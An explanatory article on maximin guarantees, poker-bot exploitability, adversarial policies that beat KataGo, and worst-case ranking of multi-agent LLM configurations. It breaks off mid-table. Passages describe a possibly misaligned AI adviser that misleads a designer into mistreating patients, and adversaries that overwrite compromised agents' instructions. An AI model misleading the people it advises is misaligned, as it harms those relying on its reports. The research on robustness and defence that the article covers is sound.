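# Worst-case guarantees for an agent with an unknown partner, and their use in ranking multi-agent configurations

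## What it means to guarantee a payoff with an unknown partner

In game theory, an agent's maximin value is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the other agents do. The idea dates from the study of parlour games in the 1920s, but it applies to any agent that has to act alongside others it has had no chance to study, such as a poker program facing a new opponent or a purchasing agent meeting another firm's sales agent. A tester can judge such an agent by its average payoff with a sample of likely partners or by its payoff with the worst partner it might meet. These two measures can rank agents differently, even in a game with only four payoffs.

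"Partner" here means any other agent whose behaviour affects the agent's payoff, whether it helps, competes or does neither. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, which may involve randomness and may depend on what has happened so far.

People who send an agent to act for them often want a worst-case guarantee, as Almagor, Avni and Ewaied observe in *Analyzing the Interaction of Optimal Strategies in Mean-Payoff Bidding Games* (2026). The usual way to provide one is to model the competitors as adversaries and follow the policy that does best against them. They also warn that such a guarantee may be far too pessimistic when the competitors are less hostile than assumed.

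### The guaranteed value of a policy

Write $U(\pi, \sigma)$ for the expected payoff when the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the partner behaves according to $\sigma$. Let $\Sigma$ be the partner set, the collection of partner behaviours that count as possible. The guaranteed value of a policy is the lowest expected payoff it can get over that set:

$$V(\pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} U(\pi, \sigma)$$

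The maximin value is the highest guaranteed value that any of the agent's policies achieves:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} U(\pi, \sigma)$$

Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook, call this number the maxmin value or security level. Other authors say safety value.

Suppose the agent can play A or B, and the partner can behave in way X or way Y. The agent's payoffs are these:

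| | Partner X | Partner Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 |
| Policy B | 4 | 6 |

Policy A has a guaranteed value of 0, because the partner might be Y. Policy B has a guaranteed value of 4, which it earns with X. If the agent has to pick one of them outright, B gives the better guarantee.

The agent can do better by choosing at random. If it plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, it earns on average $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$ with X and $6(1-p) = 6 - 6p$ with Y. As $p$ rises, the first average increases and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at $p = 1/6$. Playing A with that probability earns an average of 5 with either partner, one more than B guarantees, and no other mix guarantees as much.

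The 5 is an average over the agent's own dice rolls. With Y, for instance, the agent earns 6 five times out of six and nothing the sixth time. The worst case covers partners only. If it covered dice rolls as well, the mix would guarantee only 0, because the dice could pick A when the partner is Y, and randomising could never improve a guarantee. An agent that needs at least 4 every time should stay with B, while the guarantee of 5 is for an agent that cares about its expected payoff. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe the same split as a sequence of events: the agent commits to a mix, the others observe the mix but not which action the dice select, and then they choose whatever is worst for the agent.

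A partner that knows the agent's mix cannot push the agent's payoff any lower by randomizing between X and Y than by choosing one of them. Randomizing gives the agent an average of its payoffs against X and Y, and an average cannot be below the lower of the two. Checking X and Y separately is therefore enough to find the worst case.

The guarantee depends on which behaviours the partner set includes. Without Y, the maximin value rises from 5 to 10, because the agent can play A. Adding behaviours to the set can only lower the guarantee or leave it unchanged. If the set includes a partner that leaves the agent with 0 whatever the agent does, and no payoff is negative, then every policy has a guaranteed value of 0 and the guarantee can no longer rank them.

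The literature uses "minimax" and "maximin" inconsistently. The two terms often describe the same calculation. Minimising the maximum loss and maximising the minimum gain yield the same policy, because a loss is a gain with its sign changed. Game theorists also speak of a minmax value, which is the lowest payoff a partner can hold the agent to when the agent best-responds, that is, plays whatever earns it the most against the partner's policy. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) uses "minimax" for a decision rule that differs from maximin outside zero-sum games: the player tries to keep the other side's best payoff as low as possible. Following that rule requires knowing the other side's payoffs, whereas a maximin player needs to know only its own. The clearest usage keeps "maximin" for the payoff the agent can secure and "minmax"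 for the payoff a partner can hold it to.

### Who moves first, and who sees what

The figure of 5 assumes that the partner may know the agent's mix but cannot see which action the agent draws from it. Other assumptions give different figures for the same four payoffs.

| What one side sees before acting | Payoff the agent can secure |
|---|---|
| Partner sees the agent's actual choice | 4 |
| Partner sees only the agent's mix | 5 |
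| Agent sees only the partner's mix | 5 |
| Agent sees the partner's actual choice | 6 |

When the partner sees the agent's actual choice, it can answer A with Y, leaving the agent 0, and B with X, leaving it 4. Mixing no longer helps, because the agent may get 0 whenever it plays A, so the best it can guarantee is 4, by always playing B. When the agent sees the partner's choice instead, it can answer X with A for 10 and Y with B for 6, which guarantees at least 6.

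The middle rows require a short calculation. Suppose the partner must announce the probability $q$ with which it will play X before the agent responds. The agent earns $10q$ from playing A and $4q + 6(1-q) = 6 - 2q$ from playing B, and it chooses whichever is larger. A partner trying to minimize the agent's payoff therefore makes the two equal by choosing $q = 1/2$, at which both earn 5.

In this game, either side therefore gains one unit by keeping its draw secret, while the order in which the two sides announce their mixes does not change the payoff either can guarantee.

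### The minimax theorem

The match between the two middle rows is no accident of the numbers. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that it holds in every two-player zero-sum game (a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss) in which each side has finitely many actions and may mix them:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} U(\pi, \sigma) = \min_{\sigma} \max_{\pi} U(\pi, \sigma)$$

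The left side is the agent's maximin value and the right side is its minmax value. For any policy $\pi$ and partner behaviour $\sigma$, $\pi$ guarantees at most $U(\pi, \sigma)$, which is at most what the best response to $\sigma$ would earn. So the left side can never exceed the right, with or without mixing. The harder part is proving that mixing makes the two sides equal. In the A/B game, the left side is 4 and the right side is 6 without mixing, and both are 5 with it.

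The theorem gives a proof from each side that the agent's best guarantee is 5. The agent can secure 5 by playing its one-in-six mix, and it has no policy that can secure more against the partner's even mix of X and Y. The theorem follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, as Hansen, Hansen and colleagues note in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (2008), so a computer can find the best guarantee by solving a linear program in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

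Shoham and Leyton-Brown also conclude that in zero-sum games, a pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by deviating alone, exactly when each side is playing a maximin policy. Every equilibrium therefore has the same payoff, called the value of the game. This makes exploitability a natural measure for poker programs. A program's exploitability is how far its payoff falls below the value when it plays the opponent that does best against it.

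Von Neumann's setting was zero-sum, but maximin equals minmax in any finite two-player game, because neither value depends on the partner's own payoff. We can therefore replace that payoff with $-U$ and apply the theorem to the resulting game. A friendly partner and a hostile one with the same available actions thus leave the agent with the same guarantee. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of a couple choosing a film. The wife gets 2 if both see her favourite, 1 if both see his, and 0 if they see different films; his payoffs mirror hers. Her maximin value is 2/3, which she secures by choosing her own favourite with probability 1/3. She would get more if they saw either film together, and her husband would also prefer that, but his preferences do not affect her maximin value.

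The maximin and minmax values can differ when players have infinitely many actions. In an example from *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* (2022), two players each name a natural number, and the first wins if hers is at least as large. If she has to announce her mixed strategy first, her rival can name a number so large that she will almost never reach it, so her maximin value is 0. If he has to announce first, she can do the same to him, so her minmax value is 1.

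### Three or more players

With more than one partner, maximin and minmax can differ even in a small finite game. Hansen and colleagues analyse a class of three-player games that can be illustrated with two doors. An agent must leave by one of the doors, and each of its two partners chooses a door to stand at. The agent gets 0 if both partners are at its door and 1 otherwise.

The agent can secure 1/2 by choosing a door at random. Partners who know this can do no better than to stand together at one door, which stops the agent half the time. Now suppose the partners commit first, each randomizing independently. If they stand at the first door with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the agent gets $1 - pq$ by choosing that door and $1 - (1-p)(1-q)$ by choosing the other. The partners do best with $p = q = 1/2$. They then stand together at any given door only a quarter of the time, so the agent gets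 3/4.

The difference comes from coordination. When the agent commits first, the partners can respond with a fixed pair of positions, which requires no shared randomness. When the partners commit first, they have to be unpredictable but still move together, which they can't do by randomizing independently. With a shared coin, they could both go to one door on heads and both to the other on tails, and the agent would be back to 1/2.

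An agent that knows nothing about its partners should rely on the lower figure. It is guaranteed 1/2 whether or not the partners share a coin, but 3/4 only if they don't. The lower figure is also much easier to compute. Treating all the partners as one opponent turns the maximin problem back into a two-player linear program, whereas even approximating the minmax value closely is NP-hard with three players. Hansen and colleagues credit this hardness result to Borgs and others and then sharpen it.

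The gap usually seems to be modest. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) measures it from the side of a team facing an adversary, as the ratio of what the team could achieve with correlated play to what it achieves without. In randomly generated three-player games, this ratio settles at about 1.15. The door game is a harsh case by comparison, with a ratio of 2, because the partners stop the agent half the time with a shared coin and a quarter of the time without one.

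### Guarantee, expected performance and regret

Instead of maximising its guarantee, an agent could maximise expected performance or minimise regret. Expected performance is the average payoff over partners drawn from a stated probability distribution, which may be a prior (one held before any play is seen). Regret is the difference between what the best response to a partner would have earned and what the agent earned with that partner.

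Suppose the agent is 80% confident that its partner is X. In the A/B game four policies then score as follows:

| Policy | With X | With Y | Guaranteed value | Expected payoff at 80% X | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 |
| A one time in six | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A half the time | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6.2 | 3 |

An agent that maximises expected payoff plays A, one that maximises its guarantee plays the one-in-six mix, and one that minimises its maximum regret plays the even mix. B has the best guarantee of any single action, but it is not the best choice on any of the three measures once the agent can mix actions.

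The case for A depends on the agent's belief about its partner. A has the highest expected payoff if the probability of X is above one half, and B does if it is below. If the 80% estimate is right, an agent that insists on the guarantee earns an average of 5 units a game instead of 8. But if the partner is always Y, playing A earns nothing.

The one-in-six mix is safe because it makes the partner irrelevant, earning exactly 5 with either X or Y. Other guarantees are floors that the agent can exceed, and, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out, what a maximin player actually receives depends on what the other player does. Stanford CS221's *Games*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a small example. The agent picks one of three bins, and the opponent then picks a number from that bin, which is the agent's payoff. The bins hold −50 and 50, 1 and 3, and −5 and 15. The middle bin guarantees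 1 and averages 2 if the opponent picks at random. The last bin averages 5 against that opponent, but gives the agent −5 against one that picks the lower number.

Regret needs more explanation, since it is itself a worst-case criterion. Hargreaves Heap and Seven, who refer to Savage's work of 1951 for the idea, describe it as a worst-case rule applied to a transformed game. The transformation replaces each payoff by the amount the agent missed. With X the best response earns 10, so A misses nothing and B misses 6. With Y the best response earns 6, so A misses 6 and B nothing. In that table of losses the agent minimises the maximum by playing A and B equally often, and it then misses 3 with either partner. (Shoham and Leyton-Brown define minimax regret for single actions only. Under that definition A and B tie at 6, so the even mix needs the obvious extension to policies that use chance.)

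The transformation removes whatever the agent cannot influence. If Y now brings a bonus of 100 no matter what the agent does, the payoffs with Y become 100 and 106. The regrets stay the same, and so does the ranking by expected payoff at any fixed belief. But the maximin policy changes, because X is now the worse partner whichever action the agent takes, and the agent should play A for a guaranteed 10. A maximin agent therefore concentrates on the partner with whom things go worst, even if its own choice hardly matters there.

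Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example in which maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices. One action pays 100 or just under 1, depending on what the other player does, while the alternative pays 2 or exactly 1 in the same two cases. A maximin agent chooses the alternative, gaining a tiny amount in the bad case but giving up 98 in the good one. An agent that minimises its maximum regret chooses the first action. Shoham and Leyton-Brown suggest using regret when the partner seems unpredictable rather than malicious, and they state that the agent in this setting has no probabilities to work with. An agent with a prior it trusts can use expected performance instead. Much of the argument over the maximin criterion is about whether the agent should trust such a prior.

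### From agents to configurations

So far, the guarantees have applied to one agent's policy. A designer who assembles several agents wants to compare whole arrangements, and there is now a fairly settled way to describe an arrangement of agents built from language models. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses two dimensions: agent profiles, which cover roles, tools and positions in the workflow, and a communication strategy, which sets who exchanges what with whom. *CARD* (2026) represents the system as a directed graph. Each node is an agent with a role, an underlying model, tools and a history, and each edge is a path for messages.

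For the present purpose a description of this kind needs one more entry. A configuration is a choice of which agents fill which roles, how they connect, and which places the designer leaves to agents outside their control. Call it $c$, and let $\sigma$ now stand for the behaviour of whoever occupies the open places. Then

$$V(c) = \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma_c} U(c, \sigma)$$

where $U$ is the designer's expected payoff. The partner set carries the subscript $c$ because the arrangement itself limits what an outsider can do. An agent without access to the payment tool cannot misuse it.

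The A/B game already contains three configurations, which have the same agents and payoffs and differ only in which agent, if either, sees the other's choice before acting. With no link between the agent and its unknown partner, the guaranteed value is 5, provided that the agent plays its maximin policy. If a link shows the agent the partner's choice, the value is 6. If the link instead shows the partner the agent's choice, the value drops to 4.

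Expected performance can miss the risk of letting a partner see the agent's choice. Suppose the prior gives an 80% chance of a partner that always plays X and a 20% chance of one that always plays Y. An agent that sees the partner's choice earns 9.2 on average. An agent that can't see it earns 8 by playing A, whether or not the partner can see the agent's choice, because neither partner in the prior uses what it sees. The risk shows up only if the set of partners includes one that would exploit what it sees.

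A designer's main control is often how much an outsider can see or influence. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who consults an AI that may be aligned or misaligned and must decide which patient attributes to reveal to it. In the opening example, a treatment helps 40% of patients and fails the other 60%. The designer scores 1 for each patient treated correctly, −1 for each treated wrongly and 0 for each left untreated. The AI receives an attribute that also splits the patients 40/60. At best, the attribute identifies exactly the patients the treatment helps and an honest AI reports this, so the designer averages 0.4 per patient. At worst, a misaligned AI leads the designer to treat the 60% it does not help, for an average of −0.6. The AI can do this even when its reports must agree with the designer's own records, a requirement that limits the set of possible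 partners. Revealing nothing yields 0 whether the AI is aligned or not, because the designer then treats nobody.

Revealing nothing therefore has the higher guaranteed value. There are also intermediate options. When 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates only 1% of the population from the rest, the AI can cause at most that 1% to be mistreated. Fudenberg and Liang's designer ranks configurations by weighing the worst case against the best case, according to how much they trust the AI.

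A designer may not know which positions in a system an unknown partner will fill. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) defines a design as a set of agents, a set of tools and a graph of who can talk to whom. An adversary chooses a fixed number of the agents and overwrites their instructions. The minimum is therefore taken over both which agents are compromised and what they do, while the tasks and the models' randomness are still averaged over. The full objective puts a weight on safety under attack and adds a second term for the quality of the system's work when nobody has tampered with it, so a design with a somewhat lower guarantee can still rank higher if it does the ordinary job better.

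## Poker and Go programs judged by their worst opponent

A worst-case guarantee is most useful in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium policy secures at least the value of the game against any opponent. If the opponent departs from its own equilibrium policy, the agent's payoff stays the same or rises.

An opponent's mistakes often leave an equilibrium player's average result unchanged. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each action a third of the time and averages 0 even against an opponent that always plays rock. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium policy never takes and that loses value against perfect play. A frequency mistake is a sound action taken too often or too rarely. An equilibrium player profits only from expected-value mistakes. Always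 playing rock is a frequency mistake, so it ties on average with an equilibrium player, but it loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern and plays paper.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much an opponent who notices such a pattern could win. In seat $i$ it is $v_i - V(\pi_i)$, the value of the game for that seat minus the guaranteed value of the policy the program uses there. In a large game nobody may know $v_i$. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, avoid the problem by having the players alternate seats. The two values add up to zero, so they cancel in the average:

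$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \frac{(v_1 - V(\pi_1)) + (v_2 - V(\pi_2))}{2} = -\frac{V(\pi_1) + V(\pi_2)}{2}$$

The right-hand side is what a best-responding opponent wins per game. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the best response is to play paper every round, which wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%. With one unit at stake per round, the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who always chose rock would have an exploitability of 1.

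Exploitability also limits losses, since a program that alternates seats loses at most $\varepsilon$ per game, on average, to any opponent. If $\varepsilon$ is near zero, the program will come close to breaking even or do better against everyone. A high $\varepsilon$ is much less useful for predicting results, because the program may never meet an opponent that beats it by that much.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) use exploitability in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* because a probability distribution over opponents may take too many resources to identify or may not exist.

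The definition is traditionally limited to two-player zero-sum games, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version for any number of players: the average amount each player could gain by changing policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, this average equals the value from the formula above. With three or more players, it measures closeness to a Nash equilibrium but no longer gives a guarantee, because two opponents may change their policies together.

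### Computing a best response in a large poker game

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear as the betting proceeds. Johanson and colleagues report that the game has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states. A computer examining three billion states a second would need about ten years to get through them all.

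Finding a best response is easier than finding an equilibrium because the program under test stays fixed. However, the responder can't see the program's cards, so it has to choose the same action in all the states it can't tell apart. The calculation therefore tracks how likely the program is to hold each hand. If the program always raises with a pair of aces and rarely with weak cards, a raise makes aces more likely. These probabilities give the responder's expected payoff at each possible end of the game. The calculation then works backwards, keeping the best action at each of the responder's decisions and adding up the payoffs of the possible outcomes wherever the program acts or a card is dealt. The result at the start of the game is the best response's payoff.

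Johanson and colleagues made this calculation practical by following only the public events, meaning the bets and the shared cards. The responder may hold any of up to 1,326 hands, but the program can't see which, so its action probabilities are the same for all of them and the computer needs to look them up only once. They estimated that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting hands by strength, instead of comparing every pair, made it another 7.7 times faster, and treating equivalent suits as one shrank the game tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces, which took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

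### Exploitability and the competition results

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, ranked programs by playing them against each other. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven entrants from the 2010 competition for the first time. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A program that folds every hand has an exploitability of 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. The last column gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant.

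| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

Rockhopper came first in the competition but only fourth by exploitability. It beat, by a tiny margin, a program less than half as exploitable. The other six programs rank in nearly the same order on both measures. The two Hyperboreans swap places, but within the margin of error, and the only clear reversal is between PULPO and GS6.IRO.

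PULPO shows what a program can gain by giving up its guarantee. It never randomizes, which makes it more exploitable but also helps it win more from weak opponents. It won the competition's other event, which ranked programs by their total winnings against the field. (Some methods adapt to weak opponents while keeping the guarantee, and repeated games are their natural setting.)

These programs were exploitable mainly because their designers had solved a simplified game. Full hold'em was too large to solve, so they grouped similar hands together, computed a near-equilibrium for the smaller game and used the result in the real one. A policy computed this way has a good guarantee only against opponents that also treat the grouped hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues found that finer groupings consistently reduced exploitability in full hold'em, but running the solver for longer did not.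 Longer runs kept improving the guarantee against opponents that used the same grouping, while exploitability in full hold'em fell quickly at first and then climbed slowly.

### The solution of limit hold'em

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) presented an almost unexploitable policy for the full game in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. They produced their program, Cepheus, with an algorithm that repeatedly plays against itself and, at every decision point, shifts towards the actions that would have done better so far. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 computers and used 900 processor-years. A best-response calculation of the kind Johanson and colleagues had developed then gave the policy's exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game.

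The extended version, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), explains why the game counts as "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the policy secures the game's value from the opening position, but may not be optimal in positions that good play never reaches. "Essentially" allows for the remaining error. A perfect adversary who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard deviation of a little over 0.6 thousandths of a big blind. With a true advantage of about 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand, the adversary would still have about one chance in 20 of finishing behind Cepheus, and a lifetime of play would be too short to detect any smaller advantage with 95% confidence.

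The average winnings an unexploitable poker program can guarantee depend on its seat. When both players play perfectly, the dealer wins on average between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game, and the other player loses the same amount. An unexploitable program therefore breaks even against a perfect opponent only if it plays both seats equally often.

Bowling and colleagues also played Cepheus against older programs from the University of Alberta, over two million games for each program in the table.

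| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 was the most exploitable of the eight programs, yet it lost less to Cepheus than any of its predecessors. Its designers had solved the simplified game in separate fragments, which allowed a finer grouping of hands and improved ordinary play but carried no theoretical guarantee. Most of the programs lost less than a tenth as much to Cepheus as they would have lost to a best response. Even an essentially perfect opponent is a poor way to find a program's worst case, because it isn't designed to exploit weaknesses.

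Cepheus still does very well against people. Visitors to a public website played 3.56 million games against it and lost an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per game. When Bowling and colleagues sorted the more regular players into five groups by skill, even the best group lost an average of 87 thousandths per game. Cepheus never adapted to these players, so its winnings came entirely from their expected-value mistakes.

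### No-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any number of chips, and the competition version has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016) approximated one in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. Their method, local best response, uses the program's own action probabilities to work out how likely the program is to hold each hand, then takes the action with the highest expected winnings if neither side bets again. Because this is a legal strategy, it can't win more than the true best response, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

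Lisý and Bowling used local best response to test Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 competition, and two older Hyperborean programs. Every match among the competition's top three had been decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Local best response won about 4 big blinds per hand from Slumbot, 3.3 from Act1, and more from the Hyperboreans. Against its worst opponent, each program loses at least four times as much as it would by folding every hand.

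Act1 was the least exploitable of the four by this test, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. This ranking is less certain than the exact one for limit hold'em, because the test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, which may be far below the true value. Lisý and Bowling give the example of a program that used full information about the cards but only a few bet sizes. When restricted to the same bet sizes, a full best response won 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it, while local best response lost 536. Local best response won 2,400 with a wider choice of bets, so a tester who had tried it with only the few bet sizes would have found no weakness.

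### Exploitability in recent work

By 2025, exploitability could be measured exactly in a wider set of games. Rudolph and colleagues published fast calculations for five of them, including a form of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of decision points, and the calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. They used it to compare seven learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Simple general-purpose methods matched or beat algorithms designed specifically for games with hidden information. When the trained programs played each other, the results followed a pattern similar to their exploitability. This is some evidence that ranking programs by their worst case also indicates how well they do in ordinary play, though it comes from only five games, four of them rather alike.

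More computation during play doesn't always improve the worst-case guarantee. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), one method that recomputes the policy at each decision seemed to make already strong starting policies slightly more exploitable in two small card games, even with extra time.

For larger games, researchers still train an opponent and measure how much it wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker, this way. The trained opponents won about 1 unit per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. In the three-player game, one trained opponent played against two copies of Solly, so the test did not cover the case where both of Solly's opponents work against it.

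Language models have mostly faced a weaker test. Provost and colleagues had them play no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program close to equilibrium. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 thousandths of a big blind per hand. GPT-4 lost 1,362, and a program that always folded lost 646. *PokerSkill* (2026), which gives a model detailed written rules of poker strategy, reduced GPT-5.5's loss to the same opponent to 57.

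These scores show rapid progress in average play, but they reflect only expected-value mistakes because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents. Provost and colleagues think the models they tested are probably highly exploitable, because they randomize too little. In one common situation GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold whenever it did. The loss of 57 is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and judging by Slumbot's history, the true figure could be many times larger.

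### Adversaries against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and both can see the whole position. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It is clearly very strong on average. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match, but only with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, Shin said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

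Four years earlier, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and during training they could query its neural network but couldn't see the weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It exploited a detail of the scoring rules, and a simple patch stopped it.

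Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It exposed a deeper flaw, which is that KataGo badly misjudges the safety of large groups of its own stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it lost the group. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for it to play well above the best human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

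These results give an upper bound on KataGo's guaranteed score. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an optimal player that alternates colours would average at least 0.5 against any opponent. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo's guaranteed score was at most about 0.03, close to the minimum of 0.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who in turn beat amateurs. The four therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength. Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer among highly skilled players, so Wang and colleagues had some reason not to expect one here.

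### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that exposed the flaw. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was the developers' own, after more than twice as much of this training. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with KataGo learning to beat each new adversary before the next one trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the old type was the cause. New adversaries beat all three:

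| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The two rows for nine rounds come from different adversaries. The one that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much computation to train as the program it beat, but it won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The adversary from the last round of alternating training took 26% as much computation and remained effective when KataGo examined many positions per move.

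Every row involves some variant of the ring-shaped group. The defended programs learned to handle the variants they had trained on and failed on others that a human would find no harder. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer attributes this to the training data. There are a vast number of such positions and they rarely arise in self-play, so the network sees too few of them to learn the general rule. (Self-play leaves comparable gaps in cooperative games, where the unfamiliar player is a teammate.)

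Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. The researchers suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

### Whether a rare opponent should decide the ranking

A program may never meet its worst opponent. Johanson and colleagues thought an adversary was unlikely to win the full worst-case amount without knowing the program's complete policy in advance. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited its flaws before they did.

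The no-limit results show how strange a purely worst-case ranking can be, since it places a program that folds every hand above Slumbot, the runner-up in its competition. Suppose the folding program loses 750 against any opponent, while Slumbot loses 12 to a strong ordinary opponent (its average loss to the competition's winner) and 4,020 to an adversary that plays like local best response. Slumbot then has the better average as long as fewer than about 18% of its opponents are adversaries of that kind, which makes it the better choice for a friendly tournament.

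The objection depends on that percentage staying low, but opponents don't choose their strategies at random. Once Wang and colleagues had found the flaw in KataGo, people could exploit it without the team's computers. One of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players used it against several other leading programs. The attack spread because it worked, and a prior based on KataGo's earlier games would have missed the change. When a program plays for money, or anyone can study a copy of it, the rarity of adversaries in its past games is weak evidence that they will be rare in future ones.

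A ranking is better based on how much computation it takes to find a damaging opponent than on how often that opponent has appeared in the past. Tseng and colleagues define robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins. For a worst-case guarantee, the partner set then contains only the opponents that someone could find with a given amount of computation. With no computation, the set contains only familiar opponents, and with unlimited computation, the worst case becomes full exploitability.

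Between those extremes, the measure can distinguish between programs that all have poor absolute guarantees. Searching 4,096 positions per move, the original KataGo lost 97% of its games to an adversary that took about 2,200 GPU-days to train. The version defended over nine rounds lost 4% to a fresh adversary that had stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days. The defended version looks better, but the result covers only one method of attack, and a method that needs less compute could reverse the order.

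## Learning about a partner in repeated games without losing the guarantee

An agent that plays the same game with the same partner thousands of times can learn how that partner behaves. It can also ignore the partner's behavior and play its maximin policy in every round, which secures the maximin value on average but forgoes anything more it could earn from a weak or cooperative partner. Learning means leaving the maximin policy for a while, and a clever partner may exploit that. In rock-paper-scissors, a partner who plays rock fifty times in a row may be a poor player, or may be waiting for the agent to commit to paper.

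Methods that combine learning with a guarantee differ mainly in how much the agent may lose while learning: a little in every round, a fixed amount in total, or nothing.

### Three requirements for a learner

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, consider an agent that knows the payoffs, sees every action and cares about its average payoff over a long game. Before play starts, the designer names a target class of partners, such as those that play the same mix in every round. In a two-player game the agent must then meet three requirements:

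| Requirement | Partner | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
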